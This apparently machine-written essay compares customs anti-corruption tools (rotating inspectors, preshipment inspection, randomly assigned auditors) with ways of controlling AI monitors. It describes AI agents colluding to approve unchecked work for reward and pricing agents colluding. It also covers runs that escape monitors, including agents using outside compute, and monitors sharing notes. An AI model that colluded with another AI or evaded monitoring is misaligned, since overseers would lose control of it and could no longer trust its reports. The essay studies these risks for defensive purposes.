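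Requiring a monitor to check every run does not show which runs were missed. Customs had a similar rule at Toamasina, where GasyNet was supposed to receive every declaration, but some never reached it. A reconciliation, which compares two records that should match, exposed the gap. An AI developer would compare a record of everything its models ran with a record of everything a monitor checked.

Suppose a company's computing cluster records 10,000 agent runs in a day, while its monitors record 9,930. The company should investigate the 70 missing runs even though they are only 0.7 percent. If they come from many unrelated projects, a software failure is a plausible explanation. If they mostly involve one agent, or if runs go missing in the same few minutes each night, the company has a more serious problem.

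A monitor might be active for only part of a long run, which counting runs would not detect. The IT staff at Toamasina switched off the notice for short periods, which a daily check that the system was on could easily have missed. The developer should also compare how much text each model produced with how much of it the monitor received, often enough to act on the result.

The two records have to come from separate sources. If the monitoring system produced both, a run it never received would be missing from both, and the records would still match. Customs had a natural second source because goods had to clear before they could leave the port. An AI run has no such clearance step, but it does need computing hardware, so records of hardware use are probably the closest substitute. They would not help with an agent that had obtained computing power outside the company, since its work would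 appear in neither record.

Developers may also want someone else to make the comparison, as customs had GasyNet do. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test the companies' claims about monitoring, and they have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The first claim on their list is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally. An evaluator with access to the hardware records could test this without relying on the company's count. Even a perfect match would show only that each run had a monitor, and those monitors could all be copies of the same dishonest one.

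## Rotating inspectors and replacing monitors

Even under a fair random draw, the same inspectors and brokers keep meeting. Rotation tries to prevent lasting relationships by moving the inspectors on.

U4 distinguishes between moving inspectors to a different port or border crossing, changing who works which shift, and moving inspectors to a different task. Five years is the most common interval between rotations in EU border agencies, while Ukraine created mobile customs units that rotated all their staff every month. Italy's customs agency sets shorter postings for riskier jobs.

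### Why a stranger is harder to bribe

A trader who offers a bribe to an unfamiliar inspector doesn't know whether the inspector will refuse it, report it, or take the money and charge the full tax anyway. Rotation also reduces the number of future bribes an inspector can expect. Suppose the shoes arrive once a month and the inspector gets $2,000 for each shipment. An inspector who will stay for five years can expect 59 more bribes after the first, worth $118,000 in total, and would lose them by cheating the trader. An inspector who leaves after two months would lose only one bribe, worth $2,000.

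Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested the idea in a laboratory. An earlier version, Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999), gives the full rules. Most of the players were students in Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. Each of the 30 rounds went as follows:

1. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm another 2 talers.
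2. The official accepted or rejected the offer. An official who accepted received three times the amount.
3. After each accepted bribe, there was a 0.3 percent chance that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned.
4. The official made either an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, or a harmful one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. The harmful decision also cost each of the 16 other players 3 talers.

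If the firm paid 6 talers and the official decided in its favour, both ended the round with 48. But an official who took the 6 talers and decided honestly got 54, and the firm got 28. Deciding honestly after taking the money always earned the official more in that round, so a selfish official had a reason to favour the firm only if the same firm might pay again.

Abbink compared 18 pairs from an earlier experiment, who had played together for all 30 rounds, with 27 firms and 27 officials who changed partners at random every round.

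| | Same partner | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Bribes fell by almost half and harmful decisions by two-thirds. Officials rejected bribes about as often as before, but they were less likely to do what the firm had paid for.

This rotation was much more extreme than any customs service could manage. The game also gave officials no way to report a bribe, and new officials were as competent as experienced ones.

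Later experiments suggest that rotation affects officials more reliably than it affects the people bribing them. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours. With rotation, the officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes.

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries more often kept the bribe without returning the favour when their partners changed. German firms responded with fewer and smaller bribes. Chinese firms showed no significant change, perhaps because they expected even a stranger to return a favour.

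### Rotation at real borders

The evidence from customs itself is much weaker. Moldova rotated 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. According to U4, the customs administration reported that its office in Cahul, where 80 percent of the staff had changed, then collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. But one week's revenue at one office could reflect a few large shipments or the attention that came with the reform.

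In a Kenyan survey of 107 customs workers, 70 percent agreed that rotation had improved revenue collection. But this was their opinion, and some of them may have had reason to praise their employer's policy.

Bribery was common in Maputo even though customs moved its officials often. Outside customs, *Cadre rotation and campaign mobilization in China's anticorruption enforcement* found that the share of rotated officials in a province had little effect on how vigorously it enforced anticorruption rules between 1998 and 2013. This is only indirect evidence about whether rotation reduces corruption, because it concerns enforcement.

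U4 describes several ways rotation has failed. Corrupt networks in Serbia in the 1990s were large enough to adapt quickly when customs moved officers to new border crossings. In Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation failed to clean up a customs division that had copied its bribery practices from other divisions. Moving a corrupt officer can even spread corrupt methods to the new post.

Rotation also gives corrupt officials something new to sell. In Benin, customs officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took bribes to recover the money. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, who could then tell which officers would be working where. The people running the system could defeat it, as they could with the random draw at Toamasina.

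Rotation has drawbacks even when managers use it honestly. Customs agencies have to pay for moves and training, and they lose officers' knowledge of local traders, goods and routines. In El Salvador, poor planning left some rotated staff without the access they needed, which caused widespread delays. Officers may also see an unwanted move as a punishment, and corrupt managers can use moves to punish people who refuse to take part in corruption.

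### Brokers who outlast the inspectors

Bayar (2013), in *Staff rotation, connection building and intermediaries in corrupt transactions*, explains how rotation could create business for brokers. In Bayar's model, a client has to get to know an official through visits and small favours before it is safe to offer a bribe. The client wastes this effort if the official turns out to be honest or moves away.

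In the model, a one-off deal fails even if the official is corrupt. Once the client has invested in the friendship, the official can demand a bribe that takes everything the client stands to gain. A client who expects this won't invest. Repeated dealings can solve the problem, because an official who demands too much would lose future bribes, but frequent rotation brings the problem back.

A broker can make the deal work again by building a connection with the official once and using it for many clients. The official also no longer knows how much each client would pay, so it is harder for the official to take the whole gain.

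Suppose it costs $10,000 to build a connection with the only inspector at a small port, and a shoe importer gains $4,000 from each false declaration after paying the bribe. With one shipment a month, the importer needs three months to recover the cost, so moving the inspector every two months makes the connection unprofitable. But a broker who charges importers $500 per declaration and handles 30 a month recovers the cost in 20 days, and the importers still keep $3,500 from each one.

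Customs could discourage this broker by moving inspectors every two weeks. Bayar warns that officials moved that often would not have enough time to learn their jobs.

A tax reform in Tanzania may have created brokers of this kind. In 1996, the country set up a new revenue authority and dismissed 35 percent of the tax staff. Corruption reportedly fell at first, but the improvement didn't last. Many of the dismissed officers had gone into business as "tax experts". *How middle-men can undermine anti-corruption reforms* (Bjorvatn, Torsvik and Tungodden, 2004) argues that these experts may have connected firms with corrupt officers who had kept their jobs.

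Their model shows how this could leave a country worse off. Suppose ten tax officers each deal with 100 firms, and eight of the officers are corrupt. Every firm knows whether its officer is corrupt, and for 90 percent of firms a bribe costs less than the tax. The government replaces three corrupt officers with honest ones and reassigns all ten, so firms no longer know who is corrupt. A firm that offers a bribe to an honest officer must pay the tax plus a penalty of the same size. A middleman, if there is one, can steer a firm to a corrupt officer nine times out of ten.

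| | Firms that successfully bribe an officer |
|---|---|
| Before the reform | 720 |
| After the reform, without middlemen | 0 |
| After the reform, with middlemen | 810 |

Without middlemen, the risk of approaching an honest officer deters every firm from offering a bribe. When firms can use middlemen, bribery exceeds its old level because even firms that used to have to deal with an honest officer can now reach a corrupt one. This theoretical result depends on weak internal controls. In the model, stronger controls always reduce corruption because they make it harder for middlemen to steer firms to corrupt officers.

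### What replacing a monitor removes

A developer can rotate AI monitors more thoroughly than customs can rotate people. An inspector who moves to another port still knows how to arrange a bribe, but a developer can delete everything a monitor remembers. However, a new copy of the same model keeps any disposition to collude that the old one had, whereas a new inspector may be honest.

The main options affect the four needs of a corrupt deal differently:

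| Change | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the monitor's memory | Its trust in the agent, and any favour it expected in return | The gain and the low risk of exposure |
| Start a new instance of the same model | The same, unless the new instance reads the old one's saved notes | The gain and the low risk of exposure |
| Change the model version | Trust and expected favours, and the gain if the new version favours different outcomes | The gain, if the disposition survived the new training |
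| Change the developer | The same as a new version, with a better chance of a different disposition | Any dispositions or blind spots that the two developers' models share |

Replacing a monitor with a new version, or with one from another developer, can also increase the risk of exposure, because the new monitor can recheck saved actions that the old one approved. This is rarely possible at a border, where the old inspector's shipments have left the port by the time a new inspector arrives.

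Bayar's argument about brokers suggests another weakness in replacing a monitor with a copy. Customs clients have to build a new connection whenever the official changes, but an agent that has learned what one copy of a model will approve can expect the next copy to approve much the same things. If the agent saves what it learned in a shared file, other agents can use the file as customs clients use a broker.

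A monitor that starts afresh may also behave much as its predecessor did if it inherits the predecessor's notes, because those notes can influence its decisions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers and carried short notes from one round to the next. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, the agent set higher prices.

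The agent may also have a memory. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five AI agents played 50 games of Avalon, a hidden-role game, and remembered earlier games. They developed lasting views of one another, describing a player called Charlie as "subtle" 38 times. If a new monitor keeps the old one's name, an agent may treat it as the same partner. An open message channel could also let agents pass on what they know, as they did on the unauthorised board in July 2026.

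### Whether models treat strangers differently

Rotation reduces bribery in the laboratory partly because people are less willing to cooperate with strangers. It is unclear whether AI models are also less willing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models in a game where each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. In earlier human data, people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 percent with changing partners. None of the models showed a comparable drop. Qwen always cooperated, and Phi's rate rose from 28 percent with a fixed partner to 50 percent with changing partners. However, each model played only one run of 100 rounds in each condition, and its changing partners had no memory.

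*CoopEval* (2026) gives some support to rotation. It found that cooperation held up much less well when agents met others and learned about their past conduct than when they played repeatedly with the same partner. But *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyses how public gossip can support cooperation even when agents keep changing partners and can't repay each other directly. Rotation should therefore work better if agents can't share reports about the monitors.

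Shortening a monitor's memory could make collusion more likely than clearing it would. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that agents with no record of earlier rounds mostly did not return favours, but a record of two rounds sharply increased cooperation in most models. Longer records reduced cooperation because early conflicts stayed in the record and led to repeated retaliation. If collusion follows the same pattern, a monitor that remembers only its last few dealings with an agent could be the most likely to collude with it.

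### Replacing one member of a colluding pair

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested replacement directly, using a game in which two AI agents repeatedly check each other's work on code. The rules allow an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. But each log is at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject the work.

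The reward creates the opposite incentive. An agent earns it when its verdict on the other agent's work is correct. *PROVE*, which uses the same game, reports that the work is correct 87 percent of the time, so an agent that accepts it unread usually earns the reward. In an earlier study of ten models, agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of runs.

Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents from each of three models and saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes. Each pair then resumed from that point under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work in the next five episodes.

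| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops, nobody replaced | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, nobody replaced | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

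Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, which left a new copy of the same model. Replacing both agents ended the collusion completely if the reward had stopped. If the reward continued, new DeepSeek pairs soon colluded as often as pairs with one experienced member.

The zeros for replacing one agent came from the newcomers, which always rejected. The remaining agents still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent about its new partner made no difference. In most AI monitoring, the monitor checks the other agent but isn't checked by it, so a developer that replaced the monitored agent and kept the monitor could leave the bad approvals in place.

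Bringing in a newcomer from another developer did not solve the problem while the reward continued. Both agents were accepting again within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs, a higher rate than when Cahyono paired two new agents from the same two developers.

These agents had learned to skip a check that they couldn't perform, like an inspector who signs without the required papers. That is not quite collusion in the sense of knowingly hiding a violation. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty cases. The experiment also used only pairs that had started colluding fairly quickly, so it may overstate how persistent the habit is.

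In the test with complete logs, the agents followed the rule once they could. This also suggests a remedy that doesn't involve replacing monitors. A developer whose monitors routinely waive a check should first find out whether they can perform it.

### Switching to another developer's model

Pricing games suggest that a model's developer can matter a lot. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds. They could not communicate, and each saw only the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. Sellers acting as a monopoly would earn more than sellers who compete, and Lee measured how much of that extra profit the four captured.

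When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent, Gemini sellers 72 percent, DeepSeek sellers 24 percent and GPT sellers none. The GPT sellers captured nothing because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers, not because they were competing hard.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Sellers colluded more in mixed markets that included Gemini than the same models did in single-model markets, and less in mixed markets that included Claude. Only a market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

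Changing a monitor's developer could therefore increase its tendency to collude or reduce it. Lee used each company's cheapest model with minimal reasoning, and a monitor doesn't gain from approving an action as directly as a seller gains from high prices. The rankings are therefore probably a poor guide to which company's model would be the better monitor, but they show that a developer should test a replacement before relying on it.

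Garra found that adding an outsider can help more than giving instructions. In a pricing game with two DeepSeek sellers, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not stop overpricing. Adding a random third seller had the strongest effect.

### What a monitor loses with its memory

Clearing an AI monitor's memory avoids the relocation costs of rotating human inspectors, but it can still destroy useful knowledge. Some violations consist of many steps that look harmless individually, and a monitor might miss the connection if the developer cleared its memory halfway through a session. *PROVE* similarly argues that restricting the history of agents that review each other reduces collusion but removes the memory that makes them useful on long tasks.

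One compromise is to give the new monitor the full record of the agent's actions but withhold the old monitor's verdicts, its reasons and any messages it exchanged with the agent. The new monitor could then follow the whole session without picking up the old monitor's habits.

Cahyono's results only partly support this. After the reward stopped, deleting the reasons for past verdicts cut joint acceptance between GPT-6-Luna agents from 78 to 26 percent, and deleting their private reflections as well cut it to 3 percent. DeepSeek agents stayed at 99 or 100 percent whichever single part of their memory Cahyono deleted. Cahyono did not try deleting several parts at once with DeepSeek, so it is unclear whether anything short of a full wipe would have worked.

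## Hiring an outside inspector

Rotation changes which inspector a trader meets, but the new inspector still works for the same customs service. From the 1980s, dozens of governments hired private companies to examine goods in the exporting country before the goods left. This is called preshipment inspection, or PSI.

### How preshipment inspection works

Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, describes the usual arrangement. The importing country's finance ministry, or occasionally its central bank, signs a contract with one or more of a handful of large European inspection companies. Suppose the shoes in the earlier example are worth $50,000 and the tariff is 20 percent, so the importer owes $10,000. The shipment then goes through these steps:

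1. The importer tells the company's local office about the shipment.
2. The company sends an agent to the exporter's premises or the port of departure.
3. The agent checks the quantity, value and tariff category of the shoes, and in many programmes seals the container.
4. The company sends its assessment to the importing government.
5. When the ship arrives, customs officers decide what the importer owes and collect it.

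In nearly all programmes, the inspection company only provides information. A corrupt customs inspector can still accept a false price of $20,000, which cuts the tax to $4,000. But the government now has an independent valuation of $50,000, and anyone who compares the two figures can see which shipment to investigate and who cleared it. The independent valuation can also help an honest importer resist a customs inspector who invents a discrepancy to extort a bribe.

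The company typically charges about 1 percent of the value of the goods, with a minimum of around $250. The government usually pays, though in some countries the importer does. For the shoes, the fee would be $500. The company charges for honest shipments too, so the programme pays for itself if it recovers $6,000 on at least one in twelve shipments like this one. Small shipments are often exempt, and where figures exist, programmes usually covered 80 to 90 percent of imports.

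*Contrats Incitatifs et Réforme des Douanes dans les PED* (Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi, 2009) traces the first PSI programme to Zaire in 1963. Governments then worried more about importers who overstated prices, because an inflated invoice let them send extra money abroad despite capital controls. As governments lifted those controls, they turned their attention to importers who understated prices to reduce duty. Yang counts Indonesia's 1985 programme as the first. Madagascar followed in 1989, and by the end of 2000, 50 countries had used PSI. Governments were paying the inspection companies roughly $500 million a year in total.

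### What happened to revenue

Yang compared import duties in 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000. Only 19 had data from both before and after they adopted PSI, so the estimate of its effect depends on those 19. The other countries mainly show how duties changed elsewhere in the same years.

Countries that adopted PSI tended to be poorer and more corrupt, so a simple comparison with the rest would be misleading. Yang instead looked at how each country's duties changed when its programme began. In simplified form, the calculation was

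ln(duties) = a × PSI + country effect + year effect + country trend + controls.

PSI is 1 in years when a country had a programme and 0 otherwise. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, the year effect for worldwide changes, and the trend for any steady rise or fall in duties specific to each country. Because duties enter as a logarithm, a value of 0.20 for *a* means that duties were about 22 percent higher with a programme than without one.

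For the first five years of a programme, *a* was between 0.14 and 0.28, depending on the controls, so duties rose by roughly 15 to 30 percent. Yang then tested whether something else might have caused the rise.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties were already rising | Looked at the years before PSI | They were flat for about nine years beforehand |
| The economy grew, or the government got better at taxing in general | Looked at all other taxes | They barely changed when PSI began |
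| Tariffs rose at the same time | Looked at average tariff rates | No noticeable change, and controlling for them made little difference |
| New leaders brought other reforms | Compared only periods with the same national leader, finance minister and customs chief | The early effect remained and was, if anything, larger |

These tests make a coincidence less likely but can't rule it out. A government that hires an inspection company may also have started to discipline its customs officers, and that wouldn't show up in tariffs or other taxes. The test with unchanged leaders has a weakness too, because successful officials may keep their jobs longer.

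There is also some evidence of how PSI worked. If importers understate prices, a country will record a lower value of imports than its trading partners report sending. In the nine countries with suitable data, recorded imports rose by about 7 percent relative to the partners' figures during the first five years of PSI. Importers also seem to have put fewer goods in the wrong tariff category. After five years, the improvement in recorded values had disappeared. Duties were even higher in those later years, but other taxes had begun to rise too, so Yang considers only the early effect reasonably well established.

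To compare the gain with the cost, Yang used the lowest of the estimates, 0.14. For every $100 of imports:

- the company inspects $90 of goods and charges 1 percent, or $0.90;
- duties start at $15.25 and rise by 15 percent, or $2.29.

The government therefore gains about 2.6 times what it pays. This calculation leaves out other burdens, such as the time importers lose waiting for an inspection.

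### Why some countries gained nothing

An average over 19 countries can hide failures in individual countries. Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006), in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, examined three countries and found that preshipment inspection reduced underinvoicing in the Philippines but increased it in Argentina and Indonesia. An earlier version of the study, Cadot, Ansón and Olarreaga (2003), found no significant effect in Indonesia, so the Indonesian result depends on the method. The Philippine success is also uncertain, because importers there moved goods into channels that the inspectors didn't cover.

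In the economists' model, an extra inspection can increase fraud because PSI changes the incentives of importers and customs officers as well as the information available. Officers might, for example, check less carefully because they assume the inspection company has already done the work.

Later evidence is also mixed. Chalendard, who also worked on the Toamasina studies, found that PSI significantly reduced the discrepancies in trade statistics that economists use as a sign of fraud. *Heterogeneous Trade Effects of Pre-Shipment Inspections* (Beverelli, Braml and colleagues, 2022) covered 32 countries from 2010 to 2018 and found only a very small reduction in the gap between what exporting and importing countries recorded.

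Beverelli and colleagues found a pattern that could explain some of the disagreement. Sometimes an exporting country records a shipment but the importing country has no matching record. PSI made this less likely, but only where customs was reasonably efficient. Their estimates imply that the benefit began at a score of about 2.5 on the World Bank's scale from 1 to 5 and grew as the score rose.

Johnson, in *Committing to civil service reform*, had reached a similar conclusion from theory. PSI makes evaders easier to catch, which helps a finance ministry that is already willing and able to punish them. If customs is powerful and the ministry can't reform it, the government pays for reports that change nothing. Johnson therefore recommends PSI for countries where customs already works fairly well, even though other countries seem to need it more.

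Case studies of the Philippines, Kenya, Bangladesh and Togo fit this view. In *The evolution of customs valuation in the developing world*, Mikuriya (2009) found that PSI had mixed results for both revenue and integrity. The companies passed on few skills to customs staff, and some governments came to depend on expensive contracts for years. The only governments that improved customs and stopped using PSI were those that made a serious effort to reform customs directly.

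### Two inspectors who check each other

A government with a PSI programme has two checkers, customs and the inspection company, and either might be corrupt. In *Mutual supervision in preshipment inspection programs*, Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi (2012) work out the best contract for such a government. They argue that the company's employees are not naturally more honest than customs officers, and behave better only if their contract and surroundings give them a reason to. The advantage of a second checker is that each can expose the other, an arrangement called mutual supervision.

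Mutual supervision can be cheaper than outbidding the trader, as a simplified example shows. With only one inspector, the government might have to match the $6,000 that the false price is worth to the trader. Now suppose that a customs inspector and a company agent both value the shoes, and that the ministry can find out who is right if they disagree. The ministry promises $3,100 to a checker who reports the true value when the other does not. To keep both quiet, the trader would have to pay each at least $3,100, or $6,200 in total, which is more than the false price is worth. If both report honestly, their figures match and the ministry owes no reward.

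The two could still cheat by staging a disagreement. One would report the false price, the other would expose it, and they would share the reward. To prevent this, the penalty for the false report has to be at least as large as the reward.

All of this fails if the company and customs become partners. Dequiedt and colleagues consider this the central risk, and most of their practical advice is about keeping the two apart:

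- **The ministry should sign the contract.** In the Democratic Republic of Congo, customs itself was one of the parties that hired the company. In Mali, the national employers' association did, so the importers' own representatives were choosing their inspector.
- **The company should not also modernise customs.** That job requires close cooperation with the officers it is supposed to expose. If the company did it well, customs would no longer need PSI, which is usually where the company earns most of its money.
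- **The fee can pull the company away from customs.** A company that earns a percentage of the value has a reason to overstate it, while a corrupt officer wants to understate it. Charging for the actual cost of an inspection would be fairer, but it would remove this conflict and might make collusion easier.

It is harder to decide whether customs should see the company's report. Honest officers can use it to choose which containers to open, but corrupt officers can use it to work out which false prices are safe, because a false price is dangerous only if the company has reported a different one. A government should therefore share the report if it mainly wants to find fraud by importers, and withhold it if it mainly wants to find corrupt officers.

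When the two reports conflict, the ministry knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. If it always believed the company, a trader would need to bribe only the company. If it always took the higher value, the company could overstate prices without risk and collect a larger fee. The ministry therefore has to investigate, and Dequiedt and colleagues want the contract to specify what happens to the side at fault. A company that certified the wrong value might have to return part of its fee and pay a fine.

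Few governments have made the comparison properly. Customs and the company often had no computer link, and a single company certificate could cover goods that arrived in several shipments with separate declarations. Mauritania compared the two sets of records in the finance minister's office, but ministries generally made such comparisons only occasionally, long after the goods had cleared, and often ignored the results. When comparisons are late or ignored, a corrupt inspector has little to fear from a second report.

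### When the outside company needs checking

Yang's title refers to the idea that a government can hire integrity. An international inspection company has a reputation to protect, since it could lose contracts in other countries after a scandal in one. Dequiedt and colleagues are sceptical because four companies held more than 90 percent of the market, so an unhappy government had few alternatives. PSI contracts were also temporary, which reduces the value of a good reputation.

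Competition between inspectors can make things worse, as it did in Bolivia. Hors (2001) explains in the OECD study *Fighting Corruption in Customs Administration* that the government hired three inspection companies between 1986 and 1990. Importers had to pay a fee of 1.85 percent of the value of their goods. The government hoped competition would lower this cost, but the companies began to attract customers by undervaluing their shipments. After one company valued identical shipments differently, people stopped trusting the valuations.

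In Pakistan, the allegations concerned how the companies won their contracts. The government hired two Swiss companies, SGS and Cotecna, in the 1990s to help value imports. Prosecutors later alleged that the former prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, and her husband, Asif Ali Zardari, had taken kickbacks worth 6 percent, according to the newspaper Dawn (2015). The cases lasted well over a decade, until a Pakistani court acquitted Zardari in both in November 2015, after Bhutto's death. The News' *Zardari exonerated for ‘want of evidence’* (2015) reports that the prosecution had produced incomplete photocopies instead of the originals. In 2017, another court acquitted Zardari in a related case about alleged kickbacks and undeclared wealth, according to the Oman Observer's *Pakistan court acquits Zardari in bribery case after 2 decades* (2017).

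The courts therefore never established that anyone paid a bribe for these contracts. The allegations still point to a risk that mutual supervision can't remove. If the people who award the contract are corrupt, they can choose a compliant company or ignore the inspectors' reports. Dequiedt and colleagues acknowledge that their advice assumes a government that wants honest inspection.

Governments gave up most PSI. Mikuriya reports that traditional contracts fell from 41 in 2001 to 14 in 2008. One reason was that the World Trade Organization (WTO) had adopted new valuation rules, which let customs use the inspection company's price to question a declaration but no longer to set the value. The WTO's *Measure 10.5*, part of a trade agreement that took effect in 2017, forbids members to require PSI for tariff classification or customs valuation and encourages them not to introduce it for other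 purposes. Beverelli and colleagues calculate that imports subject to PSI shrank from $700 billion in 2010 to $87 billion in 2018.

The main objection to PSI was cost. The International Trade Centre's *Getting Down to Business*, a guide to the agreement, describes mandatory inspections as a potentially unnecessary and costly barrier to trade. Beverelli and colleagues estimate that dropping PSI raised total imports in the countries they studied by 2.6 percent. The ban is therefore weak evidence about whether PSI reduced corruption, because a government could reasonably abandon a programme that caught some fraud if it also slowed honest importers.

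### What changed when polluters stopped paying their auditors

In Bolivia, the inspected party was also the inspector's customer. The best test of whether this matters comes from pollution control in India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly report from a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure the plant's emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included some safeguards that customs services use. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

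Neither the plants, the auditors nor the regulator trusted the reports. A plant could reportedly buy one for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably making up the figures.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system and left the others under the old one.

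| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price the two agreed | A central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of proper measurements |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Technicians, who repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing | Higher pay, from the second year |

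The technicians measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Towards the end of the experiment, they also took readings at some of the plants still under the old system, so the researchers could see how far those auditors' reports were from the truth.

Under the old system, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file such a false report. On average, readings under the old system were too low by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). The new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50 to 70 percent of that gap.

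Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This strongly supports the view that an outside inspector's honesty depends on the terms of the job.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for serious violations, so these plants risked the most from an accurate report.

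Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reporting seems to have improved further once pay depended on accuracy, but that evidence did not come from random variation. The results therefore don't show that central payment alone would have been enough. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no risk of a repeat measurement could collect the fee without doing the audit.

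Measuring pollution is also easier than valuing imports. A technician can return two weeks later and measure the same chimney, but by then a container of shoes may already be in the shops.

### Who hires the outsider for an AI system

An AI developer can use another developer's model to monitor its agents, or it can let an independent organisation examine its systems and its monitoring. These arrangements need different rules about payment because they have different principals.

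A developer that buys a monitor to watch its own agents is in roughly the position of a government that buys preshipment inspection (PSI). The developer is the principal, so it can reasonably choose and pay for the monitor. The agent being checked does neither. The main danger is that the developer will prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts its product, even if that monitor misses more misconduct.

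When the public or a regulator wants to know whether the developer itself is being careful, the developer is the one being inspected. If it can choose and pay the evaluator, and hire a different one next year, it is in much the same position as a polluting plant in Gujarat. The evaluator may be honest, as some of Gujarat's auditors may have been, but it has a financial reason to be lenient.

Following Gujarat's example, a regulator could collect a fee from all large developers, pay evaluators a fixed rate from a common fund and assign them to developers at random. It would also need another team to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would work only if there were enough qualified evaluators. With only a few, the same developers and evaluators would keep meeting, as officials and traders did in Tunisia.

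What an inspector is allowed to examine matters as much as how the inspector is paid. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw far more at OpenAI than an outsider could learn from using a public model, but they had agreed not to investigate the origins of the agents' behaviour. In Gujarat, the regulator fixed what every auditor had to measure, so a plant could not ask its auditor to skip a chimney.

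Evaluators who work inside AI companies, as monika_j and Hobbhahn propose, should be able to see more if they can inspect records the company did not select for them. But the longer they work beside the company's staff, the more they risk becoming partners. Dequiedt and colleagues feared this would happen when the same company both inspected imports and modernised customs. An evaluator would have a similar conflict if a developer also paid it for advice on improving the developer's monitors.

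AI companies will worry about their secrets, as exporters did. The WTO's 1994 Agreement on Preshipment Inspection deals with this by letting inspection companies share confidential business information with the government that hired them but not with other parties. A similar rule would let an AI evaluator give its full findings to a regulator but not to the developer's competitors.

A monitor from another developer raises this problem more directly, because it has to read the agent's work, which may include valuable code. A developer could avoid sending that work to a rival by running an openly available model on its own computers. That model might be weaker than the best commercial one, but that matters less if it makes different mistakes.

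### Who has to act on the report

PSI often failed because a ministry received an accurate report and did nothing with it. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A finding from an outside evaluator needs a named person who must respond by a deadline, much like the 30 minutes OpenAI's teams have to show that a serious alert is false. If the finding concerns the developer's own conduct, that person should probably not work for the developer.

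A developer that uses two monitors also needs a rule for when they disagree. If its own monitor always overruled the outside one, the outside monitor's verdicts would have no effect. For dangerous actions, the safest rule is to block anything that either monitor reports. Blocking an action doesn't show which monitor was wrong, so people should investigate a sample of the disagreements and keep a record of each monitor's errors.

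A developer can also avoid the dilemma over whether to share the reports by having its own monitor record a verdict first, then showing it the outside monitor's verdict and asking it to review the action again. The first verdict shows how the monitor behaves on its own, and the second uses all available information. A port could try this too, but the second review would delay every container, while a model's may take only seconds.

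As with PSI, an outside monitor will probably be most useful to a developer that already acts on its own monitors' reports. If staff routinely dismiss those reports, they will mostly dismiss the outside monitor's too.

### What a different owner does not change

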